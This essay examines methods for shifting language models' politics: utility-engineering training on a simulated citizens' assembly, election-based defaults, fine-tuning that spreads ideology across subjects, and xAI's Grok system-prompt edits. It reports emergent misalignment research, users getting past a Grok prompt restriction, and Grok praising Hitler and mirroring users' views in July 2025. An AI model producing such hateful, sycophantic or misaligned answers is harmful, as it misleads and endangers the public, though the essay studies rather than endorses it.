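loss = −*p* × ln P(A) − (1 − *p*) × ln P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model answers "A" or "B". If the model starts with a 30% probability of answering "A", the loss is 0.92. If that probability rises to 67%, the loss falls to 0.64, its lowest possible value for this question. At 95% the loss is 1.03, worse than at the start, even though the model agrees strongly with the majority. The formula therefore rewards the model for reproducing the division of opinion. If the researchers had set *p* to 1 because A won the vote, the formula would have rewarded the model for always answering "A".

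A second term in the loss protected the model's other abilities. It penalised differences between the model's internal signals at every layer and those of the original model when both processed general instructions and answers. The researchers also froze the final part of the network, which turns internal signals into words.

The full set had 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. The researchers trained Llama on 10,196 of the questions for two epochs and kept the other 2,550 for testing. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% before training to 90.6% afterwards. The retrained model also moved away from the other models on the political map. Mazeika and colleagues describe its political bias as "visibly reduced", but they show the change only on the map and give no figure for its size.

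The rise in agreement is large, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers divided the questions at random, so the test pairs were new, but most of the outcomes in them had appeared in training. An average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. A model could do well by learning how the assembly ranked these 373 outcomes, without learning anything it could apply to new ones. Many of the outcomes also had nothing to do with politics, so the 90.6% figure doesn't measure a political change.

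The map is more relevant, and Mazeika and colleagues cite it as evidence that the training generalised. How much generalisation it shows depends on how many of the 150 policy proposals were also among the 373 training outcomes. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Llama 3.3 70B simulated both the citizens who set the target and the politicians used to measure the result. If its picture of American politics is wrong, the same error could affect both.

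It is also unclear how much the new preferences affect the model's other answers. On open questions such as the one about the painting, Llama gave its highest-utility answer 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers regard this tendency as mostly preserved. But even the original model usually gave a different answer, so changing its A-or-B choices may have little effect on what it writes freely. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

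### How the assembly was built

The citizens' profiles came from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. These details gave the panel a realistic demographic mix, but the answers were a single language model's predictions of how such people would vote.

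Six votes are also a very small sample. If 60% of all the citizens Llama could play would choose A, a panel of six would give A a majority only 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and give B a majority 18% of the time. Training averages out much of this noise because every question has a new panel and every outcome appears in many questions, but the test results remain noisy. No model could match 90.6% of the majorities if most votes were close, so the simulated citizens must often have agreed by wide margins.

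The survey doesn't record party membership, so the researchers chose to assign each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability. This treated the two parties equally, but it left out independents, supporters of smaller parties and people without an interest in politics. It also ignored the rest of each citizen's profile, so a Black woman in Maryland was as likely to be labeled a Republican as a white man in Wyoming, although real voting patterns differ greatly between these groups.

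The instructions then differed by party. The model was to vote in line with the profile's "personal biases and beliefs", but Democrats should "not assume far left ideologies" and Republicans should "not assume moderate ideologies". Both restrictions push the average vote to the right compared with neutral instructions, because they move Democrats toward the centre and keep Republicans away from it.

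A model with a left-wing lean might play Republicans as too moderate, and the wording could correct for that. But Mazeika and colleagues do not explain the wording, and they report no trial with matching instructions for both parties. Some of the movement on the political map could be due to these two sentences.

Each simulated citizen also voted alone, without any discussion. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, distinguishes two parts of this approach to democracy: sortition, the random selection of a representative group, and deliberation, reasoned debate among its members. The simulation imitated only sortition, so it resembles an opinion poll of simulated people more than an assembly. The essay also criticises relying on sortition and deliberation in general, and argues that researchers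 should study the lasting groups through which citizens organise and act.

The simulated assembly used no election results. Its demographic data described residents in 2023, its party labels were random, and the model that played the citizens had a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2023, eleven months before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

Press coverage nevertheless connected the research with Trump, and WIRED's headline presented it as a way to make AI more like him. The connection came from Hendrycks's remarks about how developers might use such a method, and the coverage was reasonable on that point. Mazeika and colleagues used a panel with random party labels, but the loss formula works with any target, so a developer could replace the labels with vote shares or the whole panel with a simulated president.

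### Hendrycks's proposal and the case for it

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind much of *Utility Engineering*. He is also a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, he has held this role independently since 2023, with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity.

In an interview with WIRED, Hendrycks said that models might eventually match each user's values, but that election results would be a good default until then. He suggested that models might lean slightly toward Trump "because he won the popular vote". He did not give a worked-out rule for this or call for models to adopt all of Trump's views.

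The case for leaning toward election winners starts with the fact that a developer cannot avoid choosing some default. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that the way developers train models makes it impossible to remove political bias entirely. A company that does nothing keeps the lean its model picked up from web pages, raters and the company's rulebooks. Nobody voted for that lean, and the people who influenced it may differ greatly from the public.

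Voters seem to have a better claim to choose a model's values than company staff do. An election includes millions of people, gives each voter a ballot, and takes place under public rules that courts can enforce. Elections also recur, so voters can change their minds. An employee who writes a rulebook for raters has no comparable authority over people outside the company.

Election results are also harder for a developer to manipulate than most alternatives. Whoever designs a simulated assembly chooses its members, their number and how the model should play them. The two sentences about Democrats and Republicans show how easily such a choice can affect the outcome. Polls have similar problems, since the wording of a question can change the answer. In an election, the rules for who can vote and how votes are counted are set before any developer is involved, and anyone can look up the result.

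The proposal is also modest. A default applies only when a user has not asked for a particular viewpoint, and a slight lean would still leave room for opposing arguments. Most models began to the left of the American public on the available tests, so a small move to the right could bring them closer to the public's views.

These arguments show that developers should not treat their own preferences as neutral, but not that the default must favour a party. Brookings reports that two models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Refusal is also a default, and although it doesn't help users who want an answer, it doesn't side with the winner or the loser. Brookings rejects demands to build more conservative values into models in the name of neutrality, though it accepts that some bias will remain. A further question is whether winning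 an election gives anyone legitimate authority over what a model tells people.

### Turning an election into a rule

A developer adopting Hendrycks's suggestion would have to decide which election result to follow. In the United States, the winner of the popular vote can lose the presidency, as Hillary Clinton did in 2016. Hendrycks's stated reason would have favoured leaning toward Clinton while Trump governed. Congress has its own elections, and different parties can control the presidency, the House of Representatives and the Senate.

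The midterm elections of November 2026 produced this kind of division. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but Trump remains president. Landers (2026) reports in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with the other party. He also denied that the result was a verdict on him, saying "I wasn't on the ballot" (quoted in King, 2026, *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*). The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so a rule would also have to specify whether a model changes when the votes come in or when the winners take office.

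A developer would also have to choose which country's voters should decide. People around the world use American models, but a user in Kenya or Switzerland has no say in an American election. The developer could use the results from each user's own country, but then the same question would get different answers in different countries. Many countries also have several parties, none of which comes close to a majority. Where elections are not free, the rule would reward governments for rigging them.

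A developer could not infer what a model should believe even from a clear election result in a single country. Voters choose between candidates, but a model has to answer questions about hundreds of separate issues. King reports that an Associated Press survey of about 100,000 midterm voters found that the cost of living and the war with Iran were the main reasons for the result. If people voted because of petrol prices, their votes are little evidence of what they think about abortion or the death penalty.

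The winners may not agree with each other either. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, counts at least five successful candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, alongside moderates such as James Talarico and Roy Cooper. Each wing will claim credit for the victory. A developer who wanted to train a model on "the Democrats' views" would have to choose between them, and so would regain much of the discretion that following the election result was supposed to remove.

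The size of the lean is just as uncertain. Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 percentage points, and no formula converts that margin into points on the Political Compass. A developer could use Gaebler and colleagues' adjustable reward to set a precise weight on conservative argument, but could not derive that weight from the election result.

Even a lean that seems small could matter. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in early 2024. After talking about politics with language models, people were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. That shift is larger than the margin Hendrycks gave as the reason for leaning toward Trump, though the experiment measured stated intentions rather than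 actual votes.

### Vote shares or the winner's views

A developer could use election results in two very different ways. It could give each party's supporters influence over the model in proportion to their share of the vote, or it could adopt the winner's views and give the losing side no influence. Hendrycks's suggestion of a slight lean is closer to the first, but his reason for it, that Trump won, sounds more like the second.

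The simulated assembly makes the difference easy to calculate. In an invented example, 80% of simulated Republicans and 30% of simulated Democrats prefer option A. If *w* is the Republican share of the panel, the target for A is:

*p* = *w* × 0.80 + (1 − *w*) × 0.30

Trump received about 49.8% of the vote in 2024 and Kamala Harris about 48.3%, which makes the Republican share of the two-party vote 50.8%. For the 2026 midterms, King gives provisional national totals of 56.1% for Democrats and 42.4% for Republicans, a Republican two-party share of 43.0%.

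| Source of the target | Republican weight | Target for A |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, as in the experiment | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Vote shares, 2024 presidential election | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| Vote shares, 2026 midterms | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| Views of the 2024 presidential winner's party | 100% | 80.0% |
| Views of the 2026 congressional winner's party | 0% | 30.0% |

Matching the 2024 vote would have changed the target by only 0.4 points compared with the even split that Mazeika and colleagues used. One vote in a panel of six is worth almost 17 points, so random variation would hide this difference. If Harris had won by the same margin, the target would have been 54.6% instead of 55.4%. So the case for moving left-leaning models closer to the public hardly depends on who won in 2024.

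The midterms make a larger difference. *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) puts the Democratic lead in House races at 14 points. Under vote-share matching, the target in the example falls by about four points between the two elections. The change is noticeable but gradual, and Republican voters keep 43% of the influence.

Adopting the winner's views would have much larger effects. If control of Congress decides the matter, the target drops from 80% to 30%. If the party in government decides it, meaning the party that holds the presidency, the midterms are ignored and the target stays at 80%, even though that party has just lost the national vote by almost 14 points. These two ways of following the winner would give opposite answers for at least two years.

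Using seat share would give yet another result. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reports that Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December, with two races undecided. That is about 60% of the seats for 56% of the vote. This gap is modest, but it can be much larger under electoral systems that favour big parties.

If a lead of 1.5 points in the popular vote justifies a slight lean toward Trump, as Hendrycks argues, then a Democratic lead of 13.7 points justifies a lean about nine times as large toward the Democrats, which he may not have intended. He could reply that only presidential elections should count, because they give the whole country the same choice. But he would then have to explain why the midterms shouldn't count, since they are more recent and also cover the whole country.

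Vote-share matching is more defensible because it reflects disagreement among voters and changes little after a close election. But a small shift in votes can still reverse the output of a model that always gives its most probable answer. If 80% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats prefer A to B, the target for A would be 51.4% with the 2024 shares and 47.0% with the 2026 shares. The model would switch from A to B, although only a few voters in a hundred had changed sides. To preserve the proportions, it would have to vary its answer randomly between users or present both positions each time.

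The method also requires data on what each party's supporters think about every issue, which vote totals do not provide. A developer would have to get it from surveys or from a model's imitation of voters. A developer with good surveys of the whole public could use people's opinions on each issue directly, and the election would add little. If a model imitated the voters instead, the result would again depend on instructions like those telling the simulated Republicans not to be moderate.

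## When training on one subject shifts a model's whole politics

In several experiments, training a model on one subject has also changed its answers on subjects absent from the training data, an effect called ideological generalisation. A developer who trained a model to match good survey data on voters' views about taxation might therefore change its answers on other subjects without expecting to.

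In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 partisan answers to questions about a single topic. They removed training questions that touched on any of the study's other five topics. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race then gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. The training answers didn't name a political side, but they expressed partisan positions on disputed issues, so it is not very surprising that the slant spread somewhat to other disputed issues.

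The effects of harmful training data can spread in a similar way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model respond maliciously to some unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects.

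### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether data that were neither harmful nor openly partisan could have the same effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 technical questions about economics. The right-leaning answers stressed incentives, efficiency and government failures, the left-leaning ones stressed inequality and market failures, and a third set was meant to be balanced. All the answers were dry and factually defensible, and all passed OpenAI's moderation check.

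The researchers then asked the models about other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday planning. GPT-4.1 acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a prompt *p* and a scoring dimension *k*, here political lean, the shift is:

Δ*k*(*p*) = s̄*k*(*p*, fine-tuned model) − s̄*k*(*p*, original model)

s̄ is the average score over several answers to the same prompt. A negative shift is a move to the right. On criminal justice, for example, the original model averaged about 0.65 and the right-trained model about 0.33, a shift of −0.32.

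Graham and colleagues use this quantity to define two properties. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from showing the original model a few of the same examples in its prompt.

Training on the right-leaning economics answers shifted answers on other subjects by a mean of −0.186, and training on the left-leaning ones shifted them by +0.168. In a more detailed analysis of ten subject areas, the mean shift was about 0.20 in each direction, and all ten areas moved significantly the expected way. The table shows some of these results, along with some everyday subjects.

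| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
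| Leisure | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Scores on the control questions, which had no obvious political content, barely moved. The training also left the model's general abilities intact. Both versions scored within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics, whereas the right-trained Mistral in Korver and colleagues' audit lost much of its ability to reason.

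Even training on the balanced answers moved the model to the right. The average shift was only −0.05, but it was significant in all ten subject areas. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's defaults. The model may instead have learned to be balanced about everything. It started at about 0.58 on these subjects, slightly left of the neutral point, so giving both sides more equal weight would also have lowered its score. Either way, a developer cannot assume that balanced training data will leave a model's politics unchanged.

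Few companies would train a model on economic theory, so the researchers also built datasets closer to commercial use. Training on practical answers about business and finance produced shifts of −0.135 and +0.131, or 73% and 78% of the corresponding economics results. Training on workplace advice with a focus on diversity produced a shift of +0.152, or 90% of the left-leaning economics result. The workplace data may not count as innocuous, since they included progressive positions on matters such as pronouns. The business data are better evidence that the effect spreads across subjects, because pricing and revenue forecasts have little to do with crime or the environment. A developer who retrained a model on a new government's economic policy might therefore change its answers on many other subjects.

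A language model had written all these answers. When Graham and colleagues instead used explainers published by conservative and progressive think tanks, the shifts were −0.07 and +0.11, so the effect does not depend on model-written text. However, the think tanks' material was openly political and covered some of the same subjects as the test.

### Model judges and hand-picked subjects

GPT-4.1 was both the model being trained and the main judge. As judge, it had instructions to look for implicit ideological signals even in answers that had nothing to do with politics, so it could have mistaken an economist's tone for an opinion. Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. The resulting shifts correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99, but language models may all make the same mistakes about what sounds left-wing or right-wing.

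Tests without a judge are more convincing. In one, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the right-trained version, 59% for the balanced version and 86% for the left-trained version. These figures average over both option orders. An earlier run always put the right-leaning option first, which exaggerated the effect because right-leaning training also made the model more likely to pick the first option.

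On the Political Compass, GPT-4.1 started well inside the left-libertarian quadrant, at −8.38 on the economic axis and −8.10 on the social axis. Training on right-leaning economics moved it to −4.00 and −6.62, which is still left-libertarian. The balanced version landed slightly further right, at −3.50 and −5.74, which suggests that much of the movement on forced-choice questions came from something other than the right-leaning content.

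Graham and colleagues chose the test subjects by hand, so they could not detect shifts on subjects they did not include, and a different selection would have given a different average. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and only models that do not reason step by step before answering. Results for reasoning models could differ, though Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in one, o3-mini, by rewarding it for bad answers.

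### Extreme answers

Some of the models' answers went well beyond conventional party politics. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. The left-trained model argued that real redistribution of power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it, when asked for the strongest case for violent revolution. The second example is weaker evidence because the model was asked to make that case.

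To measure this tendency, the researchers wrote 85 prompts that invited extreme right-wing answers and 85 that invited extreme left-wing ones. Scores ranged from 0 for no extreme content to 1 for fully extreme content.

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

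The judge scored how strongly a model resisted the extreme view, and the researchers reversed the result. On the reversed scale, a model that argued against the view scored near 0, one that declined with a brief explanation scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and a neutral or evasive answer scored around 0.5. A rise from 0.09 to 0.28 can therefore mean that the model argued back less often, without endorsing anything. The results across models partly support this reading. The right-trained model scored slightly higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, and the balanced model matched the right-trained model on the right-wing prompts.

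The ideology of the training data still made some difference. When Graham and colleagues repeated the right-wing prompts and collected more answers to each, the right-trained model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the original model.

The highest political score, 0.65 on the right-wing prompts, came from a model trained on 100 short answers that favored country music over hip-hop and pop. The model also landed in the right-authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass, which the economics model never reached. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag.

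### A smaller model and diluted data

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B. Right-leaning economics answers shifted it by −0.039, about a fifth of the GPT-4.1 result, and left-leaning ones shifted it by +0.087, about half. The balanced answers shifted it by −0.060, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The order was more sensible on the forced-choice test, where Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training. The two models went through different training procedures, so the gap in their results may not be due to the models themselves.

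Diluting the economics answers with ordinary ones reduced the spread, but less for left-leaning training than for right-leaning training. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on equal parts of economics and generic questions about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The mean shift from right-leaning training nearly disappeared, shrinking to −0.02, and only two of the ten subject areas still moved significantly. About half the shift from left-leaning training remained, at +0.10, and all ten areas still moved. The researchers suggest that dilution works better against a shift that opposes the model's original lean.

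Dilution was less effective in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender and sexuality into about 50,000 general examples, so only about 2% of the data were partisan. Llama 2's answers on other topics still shifted substantially. The partisan training answers were more openly political than the economics data and five times as numerous, which may matter more than the percentage.

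### Why a few examples in a prompt have less effect

To measure amplification, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all subjects. On new economics questions, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21, compared with −0.26 from fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones produced +0.17, compared with +0.24.

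Left-leaning examples in the prompt reproduced most of the spread to other subjects seen after fine-tuning, while right-leaning examples reproduced almost none. The left-leaning examples shifted the ten subject areas by about +0.15 on average, roughly three quarters of the fine-tuned shift. The right-leaning examples shifted them by only about −0.01, compared with −0.20 after fine-tuning, and moved the model to the left on criminal justice.

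GPT-4.1's original lean probably explains much of this asymmetry, as it did for the role-play prompts in Korver and colleagues' audit. When the examples give no guidance on a question about policing, the prompted model can give its usual left-leaning answer. Graham and colleagues add that prompting rarely overcomes safety training, and they found the largest gaps where fine-tuned models gave answers that this training would normally suppress.

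The comparison is not entirely fair to prompting, because the prompt contained five examples and fine-tuning used 200. Some of the gap may come from the amount of data rather than the method.

### Does the model infer a kind of person?

The leading explanation for the spread is that fine-tuning makes the model write like a particular kind of person. Pretraining text comes from many sorts of authors, and an author's views on one subject tend to predict their views on others. Fine-tuning could make the training answers more probable by changing how the model treats each economic question separately, or by making one familiar type of author, such as a conservative economist, more probable in general. The second change would also affect answers about crime and food, because the model has learned what such a person tends to say about them.

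A hypothetical calculation shows how weak clues in training answers could add up. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the answers were written by a neutral assistant rather than a conservative economist, and that the economist is 5% more likely than the assistant to write each one. After five answers, the odds still favour the assistant by about 78 to 1, because 1.05⁵ is about 1.28. After 200 answers, they favour the economist by about 175 to 1, because 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,300. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning follows this arithmetic.

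The best direct evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal signals into features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

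The model's state before the narrow training also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal signals from before that training to partly predict how misaligned its answers would become (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out associations the model already has.

The evidence for political training is indirect. Graham and colleagues trained one model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. Its views moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment and non-Western politics. Imitating a certain kind of professor might produce that mixture, while a general push to the right would not. Imitation explains other results less well. Models trained on right-leaning economics were more likely to choose "right" over "left" and "clockwise" over "counterclockwise" in questions about physical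 directions. A conservative economist has no reason to prefer those directions, so simple associations between words must explain some of the spread.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) provides a clearer counterexample. Terry trained one version of Qwen 2.5 to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. If the models had adopted the politics of a typical fan, the Southern version should have become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal. Instead, both changed in similar ways, expressing more support for gun rights and abortion. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

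A plausible defense of the explanation is that a team's name is weak evidence of a fan's politics, while the music answers contained remarks about values as well as song titles. But the explanation would be more useful if it could predict in advance which data will suggest a political identity.

The spread may not require an imagined person. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four small models on each of six topics and compared their neurons, the small units that make up a network. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly between the two versions whatever the topic. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-trained model into the original model moved its answers to the right on all the topics. Freezing them during training reduced the spread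 to other topics by about 20% on average, so most of the spread remained without changes to them. These neurons could represent a type of person or just a general left–right scale.

Graham and colleagues did not look inside their models, and they describe the cause as an open question. Researchers could test for it directly by looking for an internal feature that corresponds to the supposed economist, then checking whether suppressing it returns the answers on crime and the environment to normal while leaving those on economics unchanged.

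## Grok: a chatbot adjusted under its owner

xAI, which Hendrycks advises on safety, has tried to change the politics of its chatbot Grok largely by rewriting the system prompt, whereas Graham and colleagues retrained a model. Grok's lean matters more than a research model's because Grok takes part in public arguments on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@grokSet*, collected over a million posts involving Grok and found that users often treat it as an authority for settling disputes rather than as a general assistant.

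### Musk's complaints and the first changes

Musk founded xAI in 2023, partly because he thought other chatbots had a left-wing bias. He argued that making a model politically correct meant training it to say "untruthful things", and promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead (both quoted in *MechaHitler*, a video about Grok by the careers charity 80,000 Hours).

Grok's answers disappointed Musk. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that they were "woke", Musk blamed training on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reports. In February 2025 he wrote that the problem was "tough to remove" even for Grok, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Ceron and colleagues' counts of left-leaning and right-leaning training documents give his explanation some support.

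That month xAI released Grok 3, which it advertised as "maximally truth-seeking" (CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press*). Users soon got it to name Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction against such answers to the system prompt, but 80,000 Hours reports that users could get around it with a little effort. Two days later, users found another new instruction, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

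Musk was then working for Trump, running a federal agency set up to cut spending and remove programmes the administration opposed. The instruction therefore protected both xAI's owner and the head of the government. VentureBeat reported a warning that xAI could become a "propaganda arm" of the government. Musk left his government role at the end of May and fell out publicly with Trump within days, so the later changes are easier to attribute to Musk alone.

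In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated topics, including baseball. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee had added the subject to the system prompt without approval, and xAI quickly removed it. The company then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### The July 2025 episode

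On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that the company changed Grok's published prompt that weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fortune (2025), which reported the exchange, said it was unclear whether Musk himself was behind the changes.

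At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to xAI's code accidentally added abandoned instructions to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Over the next 16 hours, the bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of extremism. xAI switched off the bot's text replies the following afternoon.

xAI blamed three of the old instructions, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce views already in a thread, including hate speech. Musk similarly described the bot as "too compliant to user prompts" (quoted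 in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

This explanation fits Grok's inconsistency that day. It praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. A bot that copies its users' tone is more likely to reverse itself like this than one with a settled far-right ideology.

Some of xAI's account is hard to verify. Willison found that the instruction about political correctness does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's apology described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025)). Yet on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours working on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model rather than the prompt (Maginative).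 Both statements can be true if the prompt triggered the posts and training had made the model prone to them.

The episode did xAI little visible harm in Washington. A week later, the Defense Department announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI. 80,000 Hours reports that officials had left xAI out of the contracts until its allies in the administration intervened. Later that month, the administration issued rules on the ideological neutrality of models the government buys.

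### What is public about Grok's training

The changes to Grok's prompts are fairly well documented, but its political training is not. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to help train Grok (PolitiFact). It is unclear whether xAI used the replies. In his 12 July post, Musk promised that the next foundation model would learn from more carefully selected data, but did not explain how xAI would select it.

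80,000 Hours cites signs that xAI had also quietly switched the bot to a new reasoning model the weekend just before the July episode. If so, the weights and the prompt changed at almost the same time, and outsiders cannot fully separate their effects.

### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the prompt changes by repeatedly asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used xAI's API and recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

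By 11 July, answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the paper's findings as quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData.

Grok's answers shifted unevenly between May and July. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite". By 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. In the new prompt, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media.

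The Decoder, FlowingData and heise online describe the direction of these shifts, but none explains how the reporters scored each answer. The proportions also don't show how large the changes were, so a slightly different emphasis could count as much as a reversed opinion. If the reporters ran every prompt on the same model, the test would isolate the effect of the prompts but miss any retraining.

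xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. That version answered the same questions much more neutrally, as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did. This is good evidence that the prompts, rather than Grok's training, produced most of the slant on X.

### How much control the prompts gave

An owner can evidently shift a popular chatbot's answers within days and at almost no cost, but predicting where they will end up is harder. Korver and colleagues found that prompts leave a model's original lean in place, which could explain why Grok's social views did not move right when pushed, but not why they moved further left. Telling Grok to think independently may have made it take sides more readily, which would strengthen whatever lean it already had on each subject, though the Times results do not test this.

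Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it still criticised Musk every day (eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*).

Comparisons with other models also give reason to doubt that Grok is a right-wing chatbot. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a co-author asked Americans to judge the political answers of major models released by late summer 2025, and the participants rated Grok the most left-wing (Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*). A separate study, which PsyPost describes, compared models' verdicts on contested factual claims and found Grok well within the range of its competitors. These results do not contradict the Times, which compared Grok with its own earlier versions, because a model can move to the right and still be on the left. The other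 studies may also have tested versions of Grok without the instructions xAI gave the bot on X.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality

Musk says Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". These aims can conflict, since a truthful answer may favour one side. Some of xAI's instructions handle this sensibly. An unofficial copy of Grok 4's prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), allows politically incorrect claims only when empirical evidence supports them well, and instructs the model to distrust subjective viewpoints from X users and the media. If a user tries to force a partisan answer, Grok may ignore the demand and look for a "non-partisan viewpoint". Publishing prompts helps outsiders check what a company has asked of its model, even if xAI's published record is incomplete.

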